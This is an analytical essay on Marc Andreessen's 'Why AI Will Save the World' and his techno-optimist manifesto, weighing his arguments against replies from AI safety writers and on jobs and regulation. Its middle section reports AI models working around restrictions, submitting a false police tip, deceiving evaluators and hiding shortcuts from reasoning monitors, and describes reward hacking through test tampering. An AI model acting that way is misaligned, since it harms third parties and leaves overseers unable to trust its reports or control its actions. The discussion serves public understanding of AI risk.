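# Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

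## The June 2023 essay and its arguments

Marc Andreessen is an American venture capitalist and essayist. As a young programmer he helped create Mosaic, which Shin (2023), writing in *Fortune*, calls the first widely used web browser, and he later co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. The firm was a prominent backer of cryptocurrency ventures and now invests in AI companies.

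Andreessen is also well known for his writing. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson calls three of his essays seminal: "Why Software Is Eating the World", "It's Time to Build" and "Why AI Will Save the World". a16z published the last of these, which runs to nearly 7,000 words, on its website on 6 June 2023. Andreessen argues that AI will improve almost everything people care about. He calls the fear of AI a moral panic, meaning a widespread fear out of proportion to the danger, and expects the resulting laws to serve the largest AI companies.

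### What Andreessen was answering

The essay followed about eleven weeks of unusually public alarm about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm. They were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

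Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, thought this was far too little. In an article for *TIME*, he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to stop such runs. He later said that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first, and that he meant conventional strikes, even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation.

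The industry joined in on 16 May, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the United States needed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler, 2023). The agency could also revoke licences. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the most cited living computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

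Andreessen published the essay a week later. He told Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and that he could not let it go unanswered (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He also complained that people frightened of AI had never bothered to work out the positive case.

### The positive case

His own version of that case starts from human intelligence. He writes that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from income and health to parenting and handling conflict, and calls this the best-supported finding in social science. He also credits intelligence with building civilisation and estimates, without giving a source, that it has raised the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Because AI now lets people add to the intelligence they were born with, he argues, it should improve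 everything that intelligence improves. He concludes that people have a "moral obligation" to themselves and to future generations to develop and spread AI.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor and every adult an AI assistant that serves as coach, adviser and therapist. Scientists and artists will have AI collaborators, and leaders will get better advice, which he thinks may matter most because one leader's decisions affect so many people. He expects faster growth in productivity and wages, cures for all diseases and eventually interstellar travel. He even expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers will make fewer blunders.

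The war example shows a gap in this argument. Intelligence helps people achieve their goals, and some people have terrible goals. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, objects that lack of information is not why armies kill large numbers of people. They often intend to, and a better adviser would help them do it. Jacobs also points out that Andreessen lists the achievements of science but leaves out the weapons. These objections don't refute the claim that AI will do a great deal of good, but they do show that the step from "AI adds intelligence" to "AI makes everything we care about better" needs a further premise about who uses it and for what. Andreessen only gets to that question in the fifth of his risks.

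### The five feared risks

Andreessen places the fear of AI in a history of panics about new technology, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the Internet. He cites the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects such episodes. He concedes that a panic can form around a real problem, but says its irrationality then makes the problem harder to deal with. Jacobs asks where the archive includes people who predicted bad outcomes and were right. Nobody can estimate how often warnings fail from a collection of failed warnings.

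Andreessen then takes five fears in turn, beginning with the fear that AI will kill everyone. He calls this a category error, a philosopher's term for crediting a thing with a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that billions of years of evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. His argument has three steps: killing humanity on purpose takes motives, only living things have motives, and AI is not alive. He gives no support for the second step, which AI safety writers reject. Jacobs, who himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, points out that Andreessen called AI infinitely compassionate a few pages earlier but treats it as mere code when somebody worries about its motives.

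Andreessen also questions the method behind predictions of extinction. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. These are fair questions about any forecast of disaster. He says believers mostly reply that he can't prove the disaster won't happen. In his view they are also already calling for violence, so he feels entitled to question their motives.

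He offers three explanations. He suggests that some AI developers confess guilt to claim importance, as John von Neumann said of Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb. Others, he says, are paid to be afraid. The third explanation is that concern about AI has become a cult in the San Francisco Bay Area. To support the comparison, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform the world and reward the faithful. He adds AI examples in square brackets, with the arrival of AI as the transformation and airstrikes on data centres as the dramatic events.

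The comparison to a sect fits the believers only loosely. Most signatories of the March letter had asked for a six-month pause and a set of safety rules, and Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes was the extreme case, as Jacobs also remarks. Even if the comparison fit perfectly, it would show only how the belief spreads, since a group can behave like a sect and still be right. Andreessen spends more words here on what kind of people the believers are than on whether AI could do what they fear.

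Andreessen also addresses the fear that AI will produce harmful output, meaning hate speech and misinformation. He accepts that every country bans some content and that any platform will have some limits, but he holds that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He argues that once a system for restricting speech exists, agencies and campaigners press to widen it, and he says he watched this happen for a decade in social media. He thinks the stakes are much higher with AI because it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would give enormous power to whoever decides what it is allowed to output.

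Part of this rests on a confusion about the word "alignment". Andreessen says that people who fear extinction use the term "AI safety" and people who fear social harms use "AI alignment". Yet Yudkowsky, who holds the most extreme view on extinction, is an alignment researcher, and in his field alignment concerns whether a system does what its makers intend. That problem exists whatever anybody thinks about hate speech. The worry about a small group setting the rules for a technology everyone uses is still serious. But Andreessen does not answer the question he set himself, which was how much harm the output would do if nobody restricted it.

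On jobs he is at his most patient. The mistake, he says, is the lump of labour fallacy, the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. What happens instead goes like this:

- A new technology produces more output from fewer inputs, and prices fall.
- Customers have money left over and spend it on other things.
- The new demand creates new products and industries, which hire the people the machines replaced.
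- Workers who use the technology produce more, so employers bid up their wages.

Andreessen adds that despite earlier scares over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, by late 2019 there were more jobs at higher wages than ever before. If AI could do all existing work, he argues, prices would fall to almost nothing, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI as fast as they could to meet it. If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. This last part of the argument depends on people remaining worth hiring for something, which those who say "this time is different" doubt.

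Andreessen treats the idea that the owners of AI would take all the gains as Marx's old error. He argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so prices fall until everyone has it and customers end up with most of the value. He cites Tesla's 2006 plan to build an expensive sports car and use the proceeds to build cheaper and cheaper cars, and he notes that Microsoft and Google were already giving away their chatbots. Where inequality does grow, he blames housing, education and health care, where he says government keeps new technology out.

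The Tesla example is weaker evidence about inequality than Andreessen suggests. He says himself that the plan made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. A company can sell cheap products to everybody and still make its owner a vast fortune, and only the fortune bears on inequality of wealth. His argument is a good reason to expect wide access to AI, but it doesn't show who will own what.

The fifth fear is that AI will help bad people do bad things, and Andreessen agrees that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will all find uses for it. He rejects a ban because, he argues, AI is mathematics and code, unlike plutonium. Anyone can learn it from free courses, and stopping it would take a world government watching every computer. He would rely instead on existing law and on AI itself. Hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed misuse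 that isn't. He also wants AI used to defend against cyberattacks, disease and terrorism. Against faked videos, for instance, he proposes cryptographic signatures that let people prove their content is real.

This is the most constructive part of the essay, and also where Andreessen concedes the most. If AI can make a terrorist more dangerous, then it poses risks even if it never comes to life, and safety depends heavily on whether defenders can keep pace with attackers. Andreessen says there is "no question" that the world will be safer, but he offers no evidence. Jacobs asks who will build and pay for the defences if government is to keep its distance.

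### China and the five-part plan

The risk Andreessen ranks above all others is that China wins the AI race. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control populations and intends to export that model through its 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok. He borrows his answer from Ronald Reagan's line on the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." A month later, on a podcast reported by Fortune (2023), he was still describing two possible futures, a paradise without labour and an authoritarian world.

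The essay ends with a plan in five parts:

1. Big AI companies may build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments must not let them achieve regulatory capture, that is, control over the rules meant to restrain them.
2. Startups may do the same. They should face no government-protected incumbents and receive no government help.
3. Open source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run (now usually called open-weight models), should spread with no regulatory barriers at all.
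4. Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence against misuse, and also against problems such as malnutrition, disease and climate change.
5. The private sector, scientists and governments should together drive Western AI to global dominance, "including ultimately inside China itself".

In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a conversation with a partner at his firm, Andreessen holds that the free market should decide the future of AI. His plan departs somewhat from this, since its last two points give governments a large role. Jacobs reads this as a wish for public money without public rules, which is a little unfair, since the second point explicitly refuses aid to startups. A harder problem is that the third and fifth points conflict, because Chinese companies and the Chinese state can also download models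 that are available to everyone. And if AI is "like air", as Andreessen says when he argues against a ban, it is hard to see how one country could keep a decisive lead in it. He does not discuss either difficulty.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The plan's opposition to regulation comes from a charge Andreessen makes before he discusses any of the risks. He says the people calling for AI laws are of two kinds, Baptists and bootleggers, and that the bootleggers will get what they want.

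The theory comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body where he reviewed rules that other agencies proposed. He was surprised to find that many regulators already knew plenty of economics. He was even more surprised that companies facing expensive rules did not always oppose them, and sometimes feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support them because they have no legal competition for one day a week. Both groups gain, and the regulator is content because the law is easy to administer.

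Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), later added that durable regulation of this kind needs both groups, one to make the moral case in public and the other to provide money. He also stressed that the details of a rule matter, since bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is a 1977 clean air law that required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, as did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, who no longer had to fear that plants would switch to cleaner coal from the west.

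Andreessen moves Yandle's story to national Prohibition in the 1920s, which changes little. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI poses an existential risk, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open source. He then says that the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. This goes further than Yandle's original example, in which the Baptists do get their ban on Sunday alcohol sales.

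His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to end the problem of banks too big to fail, but he says the big banks co-opted the law, and they are now much larger. Banks can grow for many reasons, though, and he does not show that the Act caused this growth, so the example is a debatable illustration of his theory.

Altman's Senate testimony fits the theory better. Yandle himself discussed it in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), where he observed that Microsoft and Google soon endorsed regulation too, and that a company that helps write the standards gains an advantage over later entrants. He wrote that Altman's appeal might be altruistic and that nobody can know. Yandle's own rule is to judge by the details, which are ambiguous here. A licence required only above a high capability threshold would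 affect OpenAI first and spare most startups, but the threshold could be lowered, and large firms can more easily afford compliance. By May 2025 Altman was back before the Senate, asking for rules that do "not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

Andreessen stretches the theory furthest when he applies it to researchers. He writes that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too, and he lists universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets among those paying them. But he defines a bootlegger as someone who profits from restrictions that shut out competitors, and a safety researcher at a university sells nothing that a licensing law would protect. At most, the researcher gains from continued public concern, as earthquake researchers do. Jacobs followed one of the links in Andreessen's passage and found a Stanford report that described many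 benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

Even if the charge were accurate in every case, it would not show whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen concedes this, writing that impugning motives is not sufficient and that the arguments deserve consideration on their merits. He even allows that the Baptists may be right. The theory can support a narrower warning that a law passed for good reasons may end up with clauses that protect incumbents.

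Jacobs points out in his last note that the test also applies to Andreessen, who makes more money the more AI succeeds and never asks about his own motives. Andreessen closes the essay by saying of the engineers who build AI that he and his firm are "thrilled to back as many of them as we can". Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, recalled that a16z had been among the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it took up AI. The working paper *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who had served in several administrations, extends Yandle's pattern to deregulation and calls it universal. A campaign to keep AI free of rules can include both sincere believers in progress and investors who stand to gain, and a venture capitalist with a real faith in technology may be both.

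## Replies from AI safety writers and the evidence since 2023

Most of the people who answered Andreessen by name were not safety researchers. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often covers AI, wrote a rebuttal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes several long commentaries on AI a week, tried to work out why Andreessen argued as he did. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* came from another startup investor, who agreed "100%" with Andreessen's account of AI's benefits but not with what followed.

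Few working safety researchers replied to Andreessen directly. The closest to a reply is Yoshua Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), which goes through the objections he had met in a year of debates, including several that Andreessen also makes. Sceptics of AI existential risk, for their part, mostly make their case in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and hardly any scholarly work sets it out rigorously, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

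Patel concedes that much regulation backfires and that people overstate the danger of misinformation, but he disputes Andreessen's confidence that people will stay in control of something "potentially more powerful than any human".

### Goals without life

Andreessen argues that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, and that people build, own and control it. In reply to the second claim, Patel argues that owning a machine does not guarantee control over it, and gives the example of Chernobyl, whose builders did not want a meltdown.

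Safety writers think an AI, unlike a reactor, might work against its operators. Their argument relies on goal-directed behaviour, which means that a system picks actions that lead to some outcome and picks different ones when something gets in the way. A chess program does this when it gives up a knight to save its queen, or finds another attack after its opponent blocks one, yet nobody thinks it is alive or longs to win. Bengio similarly says that consciousness may not matter for the danger. In his view, the danger depends on what a system can do and what it aims at, and he points out that goal-driven AI systems already exist.

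A system could acquire a bad goal that nobody gave it, because engineers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line. They write a training procedure that sets the model a task, scores the result and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After enough long tasks, the models that score well are the ones that plan and get round obstacles. They also pick up whatever else the score rewarded. If a programming task is scored by the number of tests the program passes, tampering with the tests earns as high a score as fixing the program.

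Bengio says that engineers design only how an AI learns. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, discussed the same premise with Yascha Mounk, that developers grow an AI more than they build it. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) and Soares discussed the "alien drives" that might emerge during that process.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the rest of the argument. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Almost any final goal gives a system reason to pursue intermediate goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on, since it can achieve nothing when it is off. So the system may resist if its makers try to correct a mistake.

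In Bengio's more formal version, developers give an AI a main goal G and a safety rule S in ordinary language. No problem arises if the AI can easily reach G under every reading of S. Otherwise, trying to satisfy both leads the AI to search for loopholes, as a company's lawyers do when they look for the most profitable reading of a law.

None of this requires AI to be alive. Andreessen attacked the step in the reconstruction that is easiest to defend, rather than two further steps that are more open to doubt: that AI will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and that it will then defeat every attempt to regain control.

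Andreessen has kept to his answer since. In June 2023 Fortune reported him calling AI just a "technical development", and two years later, on the podcast a16z published as *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he was still explaining why AI is best understood as code. AI is code, but the dispute is over what that code does once someone has trained it to get results.

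AI companies have supplied some of the best evidence on this. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One version submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (*Fortune*, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

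OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Working around an obstacle is a sign of goal-directed behaviour, so these cases count against the claim that AI has no goals in the sense that matters here. Neither case is evidence that a model wants to kill anyone or that extinction is likely. Anthropic says the Claude incidents did little damage, and OpenAI found its problem before release.

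Andreessen presented "alignment" as cover for policing speech. But according to *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future*, most alignment research on leading systems tries to make them carry out users' tasks helpfully, or to reduce the risk that they acquire catastrophic goals. Andreessen was partly aware of the distinction between this work and policing speech, since his a16z essay mentions that people worried about extinction wanted to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

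Andreessen's mistake is common. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says the field can remind distant observers of "the woke and FDA bureaucrats", and argues that far fewer people work on the problem than those observers suppose. Companies do use similar training methods to decide what their models will refuse to discuss, and his complaint applies to that part of the work.

### Testing the fear

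Andreessen also calls the fear of extinction unscientific because he sees no testable hypothesis in it. One of his defenders compared AI regulation to regulating lasers in case somebody builds one that burns through the Earth's core.

Researchers can now test parts of the argument by checking whether models exploit loopholes, resist shutdown, or hide misbehaviour when penalised for it, and whether training that fixes a fault in one setting also fixes it in others. Any of these tests could produce evidence against the safety writers.

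Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to spot misbehaviour. The worry is that if developers penalise what they find there, a model will learn to misbehave without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an accidental test of this at Google, which mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning in one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the model much improved. This is evidence about concealment from a single training run, and because the misbehaviour was only cutting corners, it is very little evidence about catastrophic risk.

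Other experiments support the optimists. For *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put the models into fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not results on separate audits. So some alignment training does carry over to new situations, but a good score may only mean that a model has learned to pass that particular test.

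The last part of the argument concerns whether a system far more capable than any person would escape control, and whether humanity would survive if it did. No experiment can test this in advance. Good behaviour in a weaker model is poor evidence about a stronger successor, because a model that could not get away with deception has little to gain from trying it.

Andreessen has a point, because a theory that expects no decisive evidence until it is too late is very hard to refute, and a believer could say the same about almost any imagined disaster. One reviewer made a similar complaint about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which makes claims about what existing training methods produce. The reviewer objected that it offers no evidence from existing models.

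Bengio thinks the burden of proof lies with those who dismiss the risk. He argues that nobody can demonstrate satisfactory control of even today's general-purpose systems, and with stakes this high he wants very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. In his earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he suggested dealing with the uncertainty by averaging over probabilities, for example from a poll of experts. That may be a sensible way to make a decision, but a poll measures what experts believe, so it is not the test Andreessen asks for. Andreessen doesn't offer such a test for his own forecast either, since he never says what would falsify the claim that a world full of AI will be much safer.

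The two men also disagree about whether to delay AI's benefits. Bengio, unlike Andreessen, would accept a somewhat later cure for cancer to allow time to get the risks under control.

Mowshowitz suspected that going through the essay point by point missed its purpose. He found its arguments "bizarrely poor" for someone he regards as highly intelligent, and he proposed an explanation he calls the dial of progress. The idea is that society has a single dial that sets how freely people may build anything, whether houses, power plants or AI. Turning it up brings growth along with accidents and lost jobs, while turning it down prevents some harms but eventually brings stagnation. If the public can't handle anything more subtle, every warning about AI, however accurate, turns the dial down for everything. Someone who believes that will promote progress without worrying much about whether each argument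 holds.

Mowshowitz partly accepts the picture of a single dial. He would turn it all the way up, even though he thinks AI might kill everyone, because he expects a prosperous and less frightened society to make better decisions about AI. He would much prefer two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else. He draws a parallel with the Covid pandemic, when most people argued for more restrictions or for fewer, but policy on masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings slowly became more sensible because some people kept insisting on the details.

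Discussing Andreessen's later manifesto, Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy* points out that technological progress can be good overall even if not every new technology is good. Mowshowitz's dial is only a guess about Andreessen's motives, and Andreessen could object to it much as safety researchers object to the word "cult". But it would explain why he demands a testable hypothesis from only one side. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz has since discussed why modest prudence may not be enough and why developers need to pace their work on the most advanced systems.

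### Jobs and wages

Andreessen claims that people will keep finding work at rising wages even if AI can do every existing job. Under the principle of comparative advantage, producers should specialise in whatever they give up least to make, even when somebody else is better at everything. This is good support for the claim that people will keep finding work, but it does not follow that their wages will rise.

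In an hour, an AI can produce 100 contracts or 50 designs, and a person can produce 1 contract or 2 designs. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up two contracts for each design it produces, while the person gives up only half a contract. So the person should do the designs. Each hour of that work saves the AI 2.4 minutes, enough for four more contracts.

So the person has useful work to do, as Andreessen says. If anyone can rent unlimited AI time for $1 an hour, though, fifty designs cost $1 to make, and competition pushes the price of a design down to 2 cents. The person makes two designs an hour and earns 4 cents, compared with 1 cent an hour for writing contracts.

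The result changes if computing power is scarce. Suppose a chip shortage leads buyers to bid the price of AI time up to $500 an hour. A design now sells for $10, and the person earns $20 an hour. In this example the wage is always 4% of the price of an hour of AI time, because the person does in an hour what the AI does in 2.4 minutes. Wages hold up only while AI time stays expensive, so demand has to keep exceeding the supply of chips and electricity, which may happen for a while. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) covers a coming supply crunch in computing power.

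Andreessen's reply to the 4-cent wage is that prices fall too. In October 2023 Fortune described his vision of economic growth at 100% a year, collapsing costs and a "cornucopia" of spending power. He is right within the example, where an hour's pay buys two designs or four contracts whether AI time costs $1 or $500. Without AI, a contract would have taken twice as much labour as a design, so an hour's pay would have bought two designs or one contract.

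AI lowers the price of what AI can make, but some necessities, above all land, depend on other things. If rent stays at $1,000 a month, a person earning 4 cents an hour would have to work 25,000 hours to pay it, and a month has about 730. Data centres could also push up the price of land and electricity. Andreessen's reply works only if all necessities become cheap about as fast as labour does, or if people have some income besides wages. Cheap products alone would not produce the outcome in *Fortune*'s account of his vision, in which the benefits are spread across the population.

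The labour data for 2026 come from a much earlier stage than this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the firm did not reverse a larger share of them.

The gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Something other than writing code is limiting the supply of finished software. If it is human review and judgement, people are still the scarce input, which is good for their wages. Students seem less sure of their prospects. *Business Standard*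 reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes had fallen by more than 12% that autumn, a drop that press coverage links to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. However, enrolment reflects what students expect, and the study measured developers' output, so neither shows what has happened to pay.

### Andreessen's view in 2026

In 2026 Andreessen said that AI had reached human-level generality. In the April a16z conversation, he also argued that both utopians and doomers are "too optimistic about the pace of change", given the messy reality of eight billion people.

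The remark about pace is in tension with the 2023 essay, in which he expected AI to accelerate "very quickly from here – if we let it" and described a straight spiral up to material utopia. The two don't contradict each other outright, because he made the prediction conditional on "if we let it." He was already blaming government for slow adoption, and in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) he again says many of the biggest barriers are in regulation, policy and infrastructure. Still, the essay suggests an earlier boom than the 2026 interviews do.

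Human-level generality is a bigger problem for the essay's argument. An AI could have it without being alive, but the comparison with a toaster becomes much less reassuring, since a toaster does one thing. It also makes the essay's thought experiment, in which machines can do all existing human work, less remote. In May 2026, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), Andreessen still described AI as an aid to human thinking more than a replacement for it. A system with human-level generality could be either, depending on whether hiring a person still adds anything at the going price of AI time.

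The messiness of eight billion people is also a weak answer to the fear of extinction. It slows adoption, because hospitals, courts and schools take years to change how they work. But Bengio's worry starts inside a single company, where an AI that matched the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up work on its own successors, possibly within months. Schools and hospitals could not slow that down. The April conversation in which Andreessen called both camps too optimistic about pace also covered self-improvement as one of AI's recent breakthroughs.

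## The October 2023 manifesto, effective accelerationism and Buterin's d/acc

On 16 October 2023, four months after the essay on AI, Andreessen published a manifesto about technology in general. Many of its sentences begin "We believe", and it has a list of patron saints instead of references. Fortune (2023) put it at 5,000 words and read it as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions about it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. a16z reissued that episode on 1 January 2026, so the firm was still promoting the manifesto more than two years later.

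### The argument from growth

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, starts from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth". A society that stops growing, he says, turns to fighting over what it has and eventually collapses. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going forever. (He adds that world population may already be shrinking. It was in fact growing by roughly 70 million a year.)

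Markets then determine what gets built. Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can collect what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs, but that prices convey it. Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. The machine runs on intelligence and energy. He wants to place these in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He would raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000, using nuclear fission and later fusion. Physical goods would become as cheap as pencils, and the population could grow to 50 billion or more.

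The first premise is the weak point. Andreessen supports it with a line from the economist Paul Collier, that growth "is not a cure-all, but lack of growth is a kill-all". Collier is claiming that growth is necessary, which is a much weaker claim than that everything good comes from it. If growth is only necessary, it still matters which technologies produce it. Noah Smith, an economics writer who largely sympathises with the manifesto, expresses a similar reservation in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He thinks technology usually makes life better for most people but not always, and that a good outcome depends on choosing the right policies.

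The manifesto's best-known claim is that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, and that the deaths caused by slowing it down are "a form of murder". The point about delay is serious, and anyone who proposes a pause should count the people who would die waiting for a cure. But Andreessen counts only the deaths from going slowly. If a rushed AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, the same reasoning would make murderers of the people who rushed it. The standard is also far too broad, because it would condemn an investor who put money into a cryptocurrency exchange when it could have paid for malaria vaccines.

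### The 2% figure

Andreessen says that creators of technology keep about 2% of the value they create, and that innovation is therefore "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He cites the Yale economist William Nordhaus for the 2% figure.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated that American businesses outside farming captured only a tiny share of the gains to society from innovation between 1948 and 2001. He counted only their profits from innovation above a normal return on capital. The 2004 version of the study puts the share at 2.2%. Nordhaus reached this figure by estimating that an innovator captures about 7% of the gain at first and that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up.

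Andreessen reports the number correctly, and it supports his view that customers get most of the benefit from new technology. But it is an average for a whole economy over half a century, so it does not show what a particular AI company will keep. It also does not subtract harms that productivity statistics leave out, such as pollution. "Philanthropic" is the wrong word, because firms lose the other 98% when competitors copy them and would keep more if they could. Andreessen himself quotes Adam Smith a few paragraphs earlier to explain that markets work without benevolence.

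The estimate also depends on competition, because a company that nobody could catch would not see its share shrink by 20% a year. One of Vitalik Buterin's main disagreements with Andreessen was later over whether AI will produce such a company.

### Enemies and patron saints

Andreessen writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, and he lists twelve of its names, starting with "existential risk". The others include "sustainability", "trust and safety" (the technology industry's name for work against abuse on its platforms), "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth". He says that many of the campaign's ideas derive from communism. He offers no evidence that these twelve things belong together. They plainly have different origins, and a bank's risk manager would agree on very little with a campaigner against economic growth.

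He also attacks "deceleration", although he never uses "decels", the movement's insult for its opponents. He most fiercely attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that people should not adopt a new technology until it has been shown to be safe. He says the principle's inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s.

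The manifesto says that its enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but it also diagnoses the people who hold those ideas. It says they suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for a bitterness that turns into a set of values, and that Techno-Optimists must help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". Like the cult comparison in the June essay, this diagnosis explains why somebody might believe in a danger but doesn't address whether the danger exists.

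The 56 patron saints include economists, inventors, Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. They also include Filippo Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist manifesto of 1909 and co-wrote the founding manifesto of Italian Fascism ten years later. Andreessen paraphrases the 1909 manifesto without naming it: "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Marinetti had written that about poetry. Andreessen leaves out Marinetti's praise of war, and borrowing a sentence does not make him a fascist, but his manifesto's enthusiasm for conquest comes partly from the Futurist one. The first two names on the list are anonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

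### Effective accelerationism

The people behind those two accounts helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a parody of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the work on existential risk. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. He now appears under both names, as in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

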